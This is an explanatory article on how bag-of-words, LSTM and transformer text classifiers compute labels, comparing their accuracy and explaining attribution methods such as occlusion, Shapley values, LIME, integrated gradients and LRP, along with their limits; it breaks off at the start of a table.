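# Interpretability of LSTM, transformer and bag-of-words text classifiers

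## How do the three kinds of text classifier work, and what counts as explaining one?

Text classification means assigning a passage of text to one or more categories from a fixed list. Examples include filtering spam, sorting news by topic, flagging abusive posts and marking film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In single-label classification, each passage gets exactly one category, or label. In multi-label classification it can get several, and in hierarchical classification the labels form a tree that runs from general to specific. Most classifiers now learn from labelled passages, so nobody writes down the rules that lead from words to label. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules, or at least the grounds for particular decisions.

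Much of this research deals with three kinds of classifier. A bag-of-words classifier uses which words or short word sequences occur and otherwise ignores their order. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network: it processes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and updates a stored state at each step. A transformer updates each token's representation with a weighted mixture of the representations of other tokens. All three end in the same way, with a raw score $z_c$ for each label $c$, called a logit. In single-label tasks the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

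$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In multi-label tasks, the classifier applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit separately and outputs every label whose probability exceeds a threshold.

The sentence "we stand against all forms of injustice" makes it easy to compare how the three kinds of classifier turn words into logits. In *Evaluating interpretability of state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*, Constantinescu, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2021) trained one classifier of each kind to label tweets with moral values, including fairness and its opposite, cheating. Their transformer labelled this sentence as fairness, and the other two labelled it as cheating.

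### Bag-of-words classifiers

A bag-of-words classifier starts from a vocabulary in which every word has its own slot. Developers often add slots for n-grams, sequences of n adjacent words such as "stand against". A text then becomes a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The usual numbers are TF-IDF values (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

$$x_j = \mathrm{tf}_j \cdot \log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_j}$$

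Here $\mathrm{tf}_j$ counts how often word or n-gram $j$ occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of training texts, and $\mathrm{df}_j$ is the number of training texts that contain $j$. A word like "of" gets a value near zero because almost every text contains it, while a rarer word like "injustice" gets a high one. A linear model, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM), multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the products:

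$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, x_j$$

If single words are the only features, the example sentence has seven nonzero features. The scrambled string "all forms of injustice stand against we", which reverses who opposes whom, has the same seven and so gets identical logits. N-grams capture some word order, since the two-word sequences "we stand" and "against all" occur only in the original. But "against" and "injustice" are four places apart, so an n-gram needs at least five words to contain both.

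The distance matters because the model can only add up weights, as four invented variants of the sentence show. They begin "we stand for" or "we stand against" and end in "injustice" or "equality". A person would assign fairness to "against injustice" and "for equality", and cheating to the other two. Changing "for" to "against" must raise the fairness score when the sentence ends in "injustice" and lower it when the sentence ends in "equality". But in the sum above, the change adds the same amount to the score in both cases, so no choice of weights for single words, or for n-grams of up to four words, gets all four sentences right.

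FastText, which Armand Joulin and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2016, replaces the slots with vectors. Each word, and optionally each n-gram, has a learned vector $v_j$. The classifier averages the vectors of the $n$ features in a text and applies a linear layer $W$:

$$z = b + W\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j\Big) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j W v_j$$

On the right-hand side, each feature again contributes the same score in every text, apart from the division by $n$. Words with similar uses can have similar vectors, which is not possible with a plain list of slots. Word order still affects the score only through n-grams.

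Preparing the text can remove more information before the model runs. *BERT and Explainable AI* (Küpfer and Meyer, 2023), a tutorial for social scientists, lists removing stop words (very common words such as "the") among the usual steps for bag-of-words models. If the stop list includes "against", the model can't distinguish the example from an endorsement of injustice.

### LSTM classifiers

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997. At step $t$ the network takes in the vector $e_t$ of the current token. It maintains a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its store, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is its output at that step. Three gates, vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1, regulate the store. In the form now standard:

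$$f_t = \sigma(W_f e_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i e_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o e_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c e_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry in the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. A linear layer then turns the last hidden state, or a summary of all the hidden states, into logits. Constantinescu and colleagues used a very small LSTM with 15 entries in its hidden state, and summarized each tweet by the largest value each entry reached.

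Word order affects an LSTM through $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$. When the network reaches "injustice", the seventh word, both vectors can contain information about the six words before it, so "injustice" can change the state differently after "against" than after "for". Whether that happens depends on training, and the information about "against" has to persist through the updates for "all", "forms" and "of". A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that runs from the last token back to the first.

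### Transformer classifiers

A transformer has no running state. Its central operation, self-attention, works on all tokens at once. From the current representation of each token $i$, a layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three learned matrices. It then mixes the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

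where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight, the share that token $j$ receives in the mixture for token $i$. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side, adds the result to the token's old representation and sends the sum through a small feed-forward network. The base version of BERT, the transformer that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 768 numbers per token and about 110 million parameters.

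The attention formula does not depend on token positions, so on its own it would give every word of the scrambled sentence the same representation as in the original, much as a bag-of-words model would. To represent word order, BERT adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each position, to each token vector before the first layer. A single layer can then incorporate the representation of "against" into that of "injustice", however far apart the two words are. To classify the text, BERT puts a special classification token, which stands for no word, in front of it. A small output network computes the logits from this token's representation after the last layer.

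Google first trained BERT on unlabelled text to fill in hidden words and recognise whether one sentence follows another. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples. Küpfer and Meyer compare BERT to a student who already speaks the language and only has to learn the subject, whereas a bag-of-words model has to learn both at once.

A large language model (LLM) prompted for a label is also a transformer classifier. The user describes the task and the labels in plain language, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model generates the name of a label without any change to its parameters. Its logits are scores for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token, and in most such models each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. BERT is an encoder, a transformer that produces representations instead of text, and the owner of a fine-tuned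 encoder can access every logit. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that commercial LLM services typically return only a label or scores that users cannot compare across versions. Explanation methods that need logits or internal representations therefore often cannot be used with these services.

### Accuracy and present use

The survey *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022) collects results for all three kinds of classifier on five English datasets. Its latest version covers methods up to May 2026. The 20ng dataset contains newsgroup posts on 20 topics, R8 and R52 contain Reuters news in 8 and 52 classes, ohsumed contains medical abstracts on 23 groups of diseases, and MR contains single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

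| Classifier | Kind | 20ng | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on TF-IDF, n-grams up to three words | bag-of-words | 83.4 | 97.2 | 93.9 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| fastText | bag-of-words | 79.4 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| LSTM with pre-training | LSTM | 75.4 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 51.1 | 77.3 |
| BERT-base | transformer | 87.2 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | transformer | 87.6 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 75.9 | 90.0 |

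On R8 the SVM is within a point of BERT, but on MR it is nine points behind. The survey attributes the weakness of bag-of-words models on sentiment to their lack of word order. This can only be part of the explanation, because the LSTM has full access to word order and does no better than the SVM on MR. Much of BERT's lead there probably comes from its pre-training. The LSTM figures also come from older papers, and published figures for the same model can vary. Accuracies for BERT-base on ohsumed range from 60.5 to 73.5, which the survey links to settings such as the learning rate.

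Fine-tuning a larger model can improve scores a little further. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared five fine-tuned open LLMs, most with seven or eight billion parameters, with older methods on 22 datasets. An LLM scored best on 21 of them. The average lead was about 7 points over linear models and random forests but only 2 over BERT and similar models, and the LLMs took 590 times as long as the traditional methods to train and apply. On 20ng, a linear SVM scored 89.8 and beat all four of the smaller transformers, the reverse of the order in the table above. The two works split that dataset into training and test texts differently, which may be enough to explain the reversal.

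Prompting without fine-tuning gives mixed results. Valdes Gonzalez compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family. Claude scored higher than the best encoder on long film reviews (96.5 against 94.8), matched it on short review phrases, and scored lower on news topics (91.4 against 94.6). Classifying a million news items cost about $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted model. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that BERT-type models outperformed prompted LLMs, mostly small ones, on five of six harder datasets. The exception was detecting false statements, where the label depends more on world knowledge than on wording. The prompted model got 85.7% right on that task and the best BERT-type model 75.7%. Newer LLMs have since replaced all of these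 prompted models, so the margins may well have shifted.

Bag-of-words classifiers are still used because they need little compute, notably for selecting the text on which developers train language models. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a fastText filter that its developers chose for this reason. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a method that needs more compute, in which a prompted LLM graded a sample of web pages and an encoder fine-tuned on those grades then rated 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 hours of GPU time. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a fastText classifier for a Turkish corpus, trained on about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions by a BERT classifier. On new documents, the fastText classifier agreed with BERT 94.4% of the time and processed about 8,880 documents a second, compared with BERT's 96.5 documents a second.

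LSTMs rarely appear in this recent work. As early as 2021, Constantinescu and colleagues included one mainly for comparison with earlier results, and none of the twelve methods that Cunha and colleagues tested is an LSTM.

### What counts as an explanation

Constantinescu and colleagues follow Tim Miller in defining interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". An explanation can address a single decision, such as why a tweet was labelled "fairness", or the whole model. Explanations of single decisions are often saliency maps, which score each token for its part in the prediction. An explanation of the whole model has to cover its behaviour on any input, as a complete list of a linear model's weights does. Explanations of single predictions do not simply add up to an explanation of the whole model. For example, LIME, a popular tool that fits a small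 linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one text, can describe the classifier well on similar texts and be wrong about others.

Explanations can also be either built-in or post-hoc. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own parts. In a linear bag-of-words model, for example, the product $w_{c,j}x_j$ is exactly what feature $j$ adds to the logit. Many researchers have also treated attention weights as built-in explanations, which is much more contentious. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) applied a range of these procedures to LSTMs, transformers and a third type of network, and noted that different procedures can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

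Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against trusting built-in explanations more than post-hoc ones by default. They argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Those tests should measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

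An explanation can be plausible but false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single-word linear model predicts fairness when its score is positive and cheating when it is negative. In the example sentence, "stand" contributes +3.0, "injustice" contributes −1.2 and the other words contribute nothing, so the score is 1.8 and the label is fairness. A saliency map that highlights "against" and "injustice" would be plausible, because a person would point to those words, but it would be wrong. Deleting "against" leaves the score at 1.8, while deleting "stand" lowers it to −1.2 and changes the label to cheating. The model relies on "stand" as a shortcut, a surface cue that happened to go with fairness in its training data, perhaps in campaign slogans.

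Something similar may have happened in a real filter. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a fastText classifier trained to separate general web text from a "high-quality" set of question-and-answer and instruction data. The classifier's extreme scores suggested that it had learned to treat the format of news articles as a sign of low quality. A map that attributed the rejection of an article to its clumsy phrases would have looked reasonable, even though the real reason may have been the format.

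Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that human opinion cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, since people who already understood the model would not need one. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlighting reflected its reasoning. Atanasova and colleagues measure convincingness and faithfulness separately. For the first, they compare saliency scores with words that human annotators marked. For the second, they mask the highest-scoring tokens and record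 how far the classifier's performance drops.

Faithfulness itself has no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on one or more of these assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

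None of these assumptions is reliable. The Turkish fastText filter matches more than 90% of BERT's decisions by averaging fixed vectors, so similar outputs are weak evidence that two classifiers work the same way. Words do not contribute independently in any classifier that gets the four "for" and "against" sentences right, because the effect of "against" depends on the last word of the sentence. Any explanation simple enough to read will leave something out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it is misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or range of inputs.

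## How do attribution methods give each word a score?

An attribution method takes a classifier, a text and a label, and computes a saliency score for each token. Different methods can give the same token very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four common methods on a film-review sentence that a BERT model had classified. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the model had tied particular names to a label could have found evidence for or against it, depending on the method.

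The methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities. Suppose a classifier's logit for "favourable review" is 0 for the empty text, 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −1.5 for "not good". The problem is to determine how much of the −1.5 comes from each word. In the formulas below, $N$ is the set of $n$ tokens in the text, and $f(S)$ is the logit when only the tokens in $S$ are present.

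### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one token, runs the classifier again and records how much the logit drops:

$$\phi_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", so "good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0. Removing "not" leaves "good", so "not" scores −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. The two scores add up to −4.5, three times the logit of "not good", because each score includes the whole effect of combining the two words. Occlusion needs only the classifier's outputs and takes $n+1$ runs for a text of $n$ tokens.

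Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to LSTMs and called it erasure. One negative review included the words "i should be enjoying this". Erasing "enjoying" improved a bidirectional LSTM's prediction, which suggests that the network had treated the word as praise despite "should be".

Occlusion can miss important words when they are redundant. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and either is enough to bring the logit to 3. Removing just one leaves the logit at 3, so both words score zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

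### Shapley values

Shapley values solve this by measuring the effect of each token alongside every possible selection of the others. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are tokens, which join the text one at a time in a random order, each taking its usual place in the sentence. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the logit when it joins:

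$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ have joined before token $i$. Two words can join in two orders. If "good" joins first, it adds 2 and "not" then adds −3.5. If "not" joins first, it adds −0.5 and "good" then adds −1.0. The averages are 0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not", which sum to the logit of −1.5. In the review with "great" and "superb", each word gets 1.5.

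Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to $f(N) - f(\emptyset)$, a property called completeness. Interchangeable tokens must get equal scores, and a token that never changes the output must get zero. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores.

Exact calculation takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ tokens. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, which already takes about a million runs. That is the average sentence length in SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Most users therefore sample $M$ random orders, add the tokens in each order and average the change each token makes, which takes about $Mn$ runs. The variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times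 as many orders.

### LIME

To fit its linear model, LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the classifier on copies of the text with random sets of tokens deleted or masked. If $z_i$ is 1 when token $i$ remains and 0 when it does not, LIME chooses the intercept $\phi_0$ and the slopes $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

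The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for texts more similar to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. The linear model's slopes are the saliency scores. LIME requires only the classifier's outputs, and it runs the classifier once for each altered text, commonly a hundred to a few thousand times.

If all four texts in the example have equal weight and there is no penalty, the slopes are 0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not", the same as the Shapley values. But the intercept is 0.75, and the linear fit misses each of the four logits by 0.75. Changing the weights can change the sign of a slope. With a weight of 1 for "not good", 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, the slope for "good" becomes −0.4. The more weight goes to texts close to the original, the closer the slopes come to the occlusion scores.

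With three or more words, an equally weighted fit generally differs from the Shapley values too. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showed in 2017 that one particular weighting always recovers them. It gives a text with $k$ of the $n$ tokens the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

and forces the line through the logits of the empty and the full text, where this formula would be infinite. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits the line to a sample of altered texts. It belongs to SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods.

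### Gradients and integrated gradients

Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME treat the classifier as a closed box. Gradient methods need its parameters, or at least software that can differentiate it. Since no word is slightly more "good" than "good", they differentiate with respect to the word vector $x_i$:

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a tiny change in each entry of a word's vector. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens, however long the text. Gradient times input is the dot product of the word vector and its gradient, $x_i \cdot g_i$. It estimates how much the logit would drop if the word vector shrank to zero, and is exact only if the model is linear.

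Applying these methods to "not good" requires logits for words that are partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "good" and "not", and let $f(a,b) = 2a - 0.5b - 3ab$, which matches all four logits. At $a=b=1$ the derivatives are $2-3b=-1.0$ and $-0.5-3a=-3.5$, the same as the occlusion scores, because $f$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. A network's output usually follows a curve instead, and then a gradient can miss a word's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1-e^{-5x}$. Going from $x=0$ to $x=1$ raises the output by 0.993, but the curve is so flat at $x=1$ that the gradient there is only 0.034.

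Integrated gradients, introduced by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, deals with this flattening by adding up gradients along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information, and ends at the real text:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the flattened example, the result is 0.993, which is the whole change. In the "not good" example, starting from the empty text, "good" gets $\int_0^1 (2-3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$ and "not" gets $\int_0^1(-0.5-3\alpha)\,d\alpha = -2.0$. These scores again match the Shapley values, though the two methods usually differ on a real network. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, apart from numerical error. Computing the integral takes one forward and one backward pass for each step along the path, typically with 20 to 300 steps.

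### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the input. The total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)} = f(x)$$

The simplest rule divides a neuron's share $R_j$ in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed to it. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times its weight into neuron $j$, then

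$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 4 that received 3 from one input and −1 from another passes back 6 and −2. When the inputs to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large, so many implementations add a small constant to the denominator. LRP requires every weight and activation, and it takes about as much computation as one gradient.

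More than one set of scores can satisfy conservation. The scores 0.5 and −2.0 add up to the logit of −1.5, but so do −1.0 and −0.5. The result also depends on the rule for each type of layer, and LSTM gates and transformer attention need their own rules. In a network with only ReLU activations and no bias terms, the proportional rule with a small constant reduces to gradient times input.

### Which sign is right for "good"?

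The methods give "good" a score of either −1.0 or 0.5, and both are calculated correctly. Occlusion gives −1.0 because it measures the effect of "good" in this text, where "not" is already present and adding "good" lowers the logit. The Shapley value is 0.5 because it averages the effect of "good" over the orders in which the words could be added, including the order in which "good" comes first and adds 2. The equally weighted linear fit also gives 0.5, which is the slope for "good" that best fits all four texts. Someone who wants to know what would happen without "good" should use −1.0, while someone who wants to divide the whole −1.5 between the two words should use 0.5.

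Sarpong and Commey argue that most disagreements between methods are of this kind. They describe each method by up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the text, which altered inputs to test, and which quantity to conserve. They use these choices to distinguish Shapley methods, path methods such as integrated gradients, gradient and backpropagation methods (including LRP), and perturbation methods such as occlusion and LIME. The survey covers research up to 2024 and one later paper.

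| Method | Question it answers | Access | Cost for $n$ tokens | Scores sum to the change in output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does the output drop without this token? | outputs | $n+1$ runs | no |
| Shapley values | What does the token add on average, over all orders of joining? | outputs | $2^n$ runs, or about $Mn$ with sampling | yes |
| LIME | What is the token's slope in the best linear fit near this text? | outputs | one run per altered text | not in general |
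| Gradient | How sensitive is the output to a tiny shift in the word vector? | gradients | one forward and backward pass | no |
| Gradient times input | How far would the output drop if the vector shrank to zero, judging by the gradient? | gradients | one forward and backward pass | only for linear models |
| Integrated gradients | What does the token contribute along the path from the baseline? | gradients | one forward and backward pass per step | yes |
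| LRP | What share of the output reaches the token under the chosen rules? | all weights and activations | one forward pass and one modified backward pass | yes, if the rules conserve it |

On this view, two methods can contradict each other only if they make the same choices. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same units of text, then comparing their baselines and treatment of absent features, and then measuring the sampling error. On a linear bag-of-words classifier with an all-zero baseline, most of the choices make no difference, and occlusion, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give feature $j$ the score $w_{c,j}x_j$.

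### Choices within a method

**Baseline.** Text has no natural equivalent of a missing word, so researchers delete the token, set its vector to zero, or replace it with a special token for a masked word, an unknown word or padding. The baseline also determines which change in the model's output the scores divide up. If integrated gradients starts from "good" instead of the empty text, it divides up the drop from 2 to −1.5 and assigns all −3.5 to "not".

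Bastings and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by planting artificial tokens that determined the label and checking whether each method ranked them first. On long film reviews, integrated gradients found a single planted token in BERT 99% of the time with mask tokens as the baseline, 59% with zero vectors and 28% with padding. On the short SST-2 sentences, padding did best at 79%, compared with 71% for mask tokens. LIME usually worked better on BERT with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning adjusts the unknown-word token but never uses the mask token.

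A Shapley method can also average the classifier's output over replacements for the absent words. It may draw these independently of the remaining words, or draw only words that fit them. If "Francisco" is absent from "San Francisco", independent replacements produce phrases like "San wonderful", which may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. Replacements that fit "San" will often be "Francisco" again, so removing it barely changes the average output. Sarpong and Commey report that the two approaches can give widely different results when features are correlated, as neighbouring words nearly always are.

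**Logit or probability.** The sigmoid curve, which converts a logit to a probability, is flat at both ends, so a word that moves the logit from 5 to 6 changes the probability by only 0.4 percentage points, while one that moves it from −0.5 to 0.5 changes it by 24. With more than two labels, a word can also raise one label's probability just by lowering the logits of the others. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to the plain gradient or to gradient times input. This is expected in their two-label tasks, because switching from logit to probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same number. With integrated gradients, that number changes from step to step along the path. When mask tokens were the baseline, switching from logits to probabilities cut the method's success on SST-2 from 71% to 48%.

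Li and colleagues used a third quantity, the relative change in the negative log-probability of the correct label when a word is erased. This can produce very large scores when the classifier already gives that label a probability near 1. For example, "masterpiece" scored 104 on their bidirectional LSTM. The score also measures a word's effect on the correct label, which is not always the label the classifier chose.

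**Combining the entries of a word vector.** The gradient for one token in BERT-base has 768 entries, which must be reduced to one number for a saliency map. Users take the mean, the sum of absolute values (L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of squares (L2 norm). For a gradient with just two entries, 3 and −3, the mean is 0, the L1 norm is 6 and the L2 norm is about 4.2. On SST-2, the BERT gradient ranked the planted token first 99% of the time with either norm and 41% with the mean. Atanasova and colleagues also got some of their worst results from averaging, and suggest that it smooths out the differences between tokens. But a norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word such as "good" counted for or against the label. The dot product used in gradient times input keeps the sign.

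Transformers split rarer words into pieces, so users have to combine the pieces' scores to give readers the one score per word they expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two pieces of "lackadaisical" score 2.0 and −1.5, while "charm" is a single piece that scores 1.0. Adding the pieces' scores gives "lackadaisical" 0.5, which ranks it below "charm", but taking the largest gives it 2.0, which ranks it above. For methods whose scores sum to the output, adding preserves the total, while taking the maximum or the mean does not. With occlusion, the effect of removing both pieces together can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each separately. Sarpong and Commey want every study to state its units and how it grouped them, because scores for words and pieces are not directly comparable.

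The number of samples also matters, up to a point. On BERT, LIME found a single planted token in online comments 67% of the time with 100 altered texts, 98% with 1,000 and 100% with 3,000. For integrated gradients, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped.

### What one score per word cannot express

An additive explanation has the form $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, so it is a small bag-of-words model of the classifier's behaviour around one text. Like the single-word classifiers that could not get all four "for" and "against" sentences right, it cannot represent interactions between words. For example, in $2a - 0.5b - 3ab$, the last term is nonzero only when both words are present, and no pair of separate scores can represent it.

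*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures the resulting error. For each set of features, it compares the sum of their scores with the actual change in output when those features are added to an empty input. In the "not good" example, the Shapley values are off by 1.5 for "good" alone, 1.5 for "not" alone and 0 for the full text, a total of 3. No pair of scores has a total error below 3, and the occlusion scores have a total error of 9. The paper also proves a minimum error for functions that add two products of overlapping groups of features. In its calculations, this minimum grew exponentially with the number of features.

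They also prove that scores for groups of features can remove the error completely, and that a function with $m$ product terms needs at most $m$ groups. Three groups are enough here, with scores of 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3 for the pair. The right groups are hard to find because a sentence of 20 tokens has over a million possible groups, and a reader can take in only a few.

Transformers may have a further problem with additive scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a transformer without position embeddings cannot represent an additive model, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. In an additive model, every repetition of "perfect" raises the score by the same amount. But attention weights sum to one, so attention over "perfect perfect perfect" averages three identical vectors, which gives the same result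 as a single "perfect".

The proof is not conclusive for BERT, which has position embeddings and whose classification token makes the average shift as "perfect" takes up more of the input. The experiments give better evidence about BERT because they used standard models with position embeddings. Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule, then tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The outputs stayed almost constant, although the rule required them to rise steadily.

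They propose giving each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

One model gives each token a value and an importance. The value is the output for the token on its own, and the importance sets its weight when the model averages the values of all the tokens in a text. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but such low importance that other words outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this model predicted the classifier's new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. However, the model cannot represent a classifier that outputs 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −1.5 for "not good", because a weighted average of 2 and −0.5 cannot be lower than −0.5.

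### Impossibility results

Even correct Shapley values can leave basic questions about a classifier unanswered, such as whether deleting a word would raise or lower the logit. A second invented classifier, unlike the first, is additive, with logits of 0 for the empty text, 0.5 for "good", −2.0 for "not" and −1.5 for "not good". In "not good", its Shapley values are 0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not", the same as in the first classifier. But deleting "good" raises the logit by 1.0 in the first classifier and lowers it by 0.5 in the second.

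*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if a feature that contributes separately from all others gets the score it would get on its own. A feature's score from such a method can't alone show whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. For any score the method might give, there is one model whose output rises near the input and another whose output falls, and both receive that score. This is possible because the scores have to account for the whole difference in output from a distant baseline, so a model can behave in any way close to the input and make up the total elsewhere between the input and the baseline.

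The theorem states the consequence in terms of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with some behaviour that a test detects, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the test correctly clears. For any test based only on the scores, judged by its worst case over all the models allowed,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip would be as reliable as these scores, so a positive score does not guarantee that increasing a feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature is irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties. The theorem is narrower than that and covers only what users can infer from the scores of one class of methods. It does not apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes to the input, where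 the gradient reliably separates features that matter from those that do not.

The theorem also assumes that the possible models include all simple piecewise-linear functions. In practice, training might produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but not on images.

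None of the datasets was text, and the theorem assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. That could cover replacing a word with any other in the vocabulary, but not deleting it, because a token that is either present or absent has only two values. The pair of invented classifiers shows that the same ambiguity can arise with deletion.

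They propose deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on those features over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about a single edit need far fewer runs. To find out what deleting "good" would do, a user can delete it and run the classifier once more.

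## Can a bag-of-words classifier be understood from its weights?

In a linear bag-of-words classifier, each word's contribution to the logit is exactly its weight times its value, so it doesn't have to be estimated. The table shows these contributions for "we stand against all forms of injustice", using invented numbers. A positive logit means fairness and a negative one means cheating.

| Word | TF-IDF value | Weight | Contribution |
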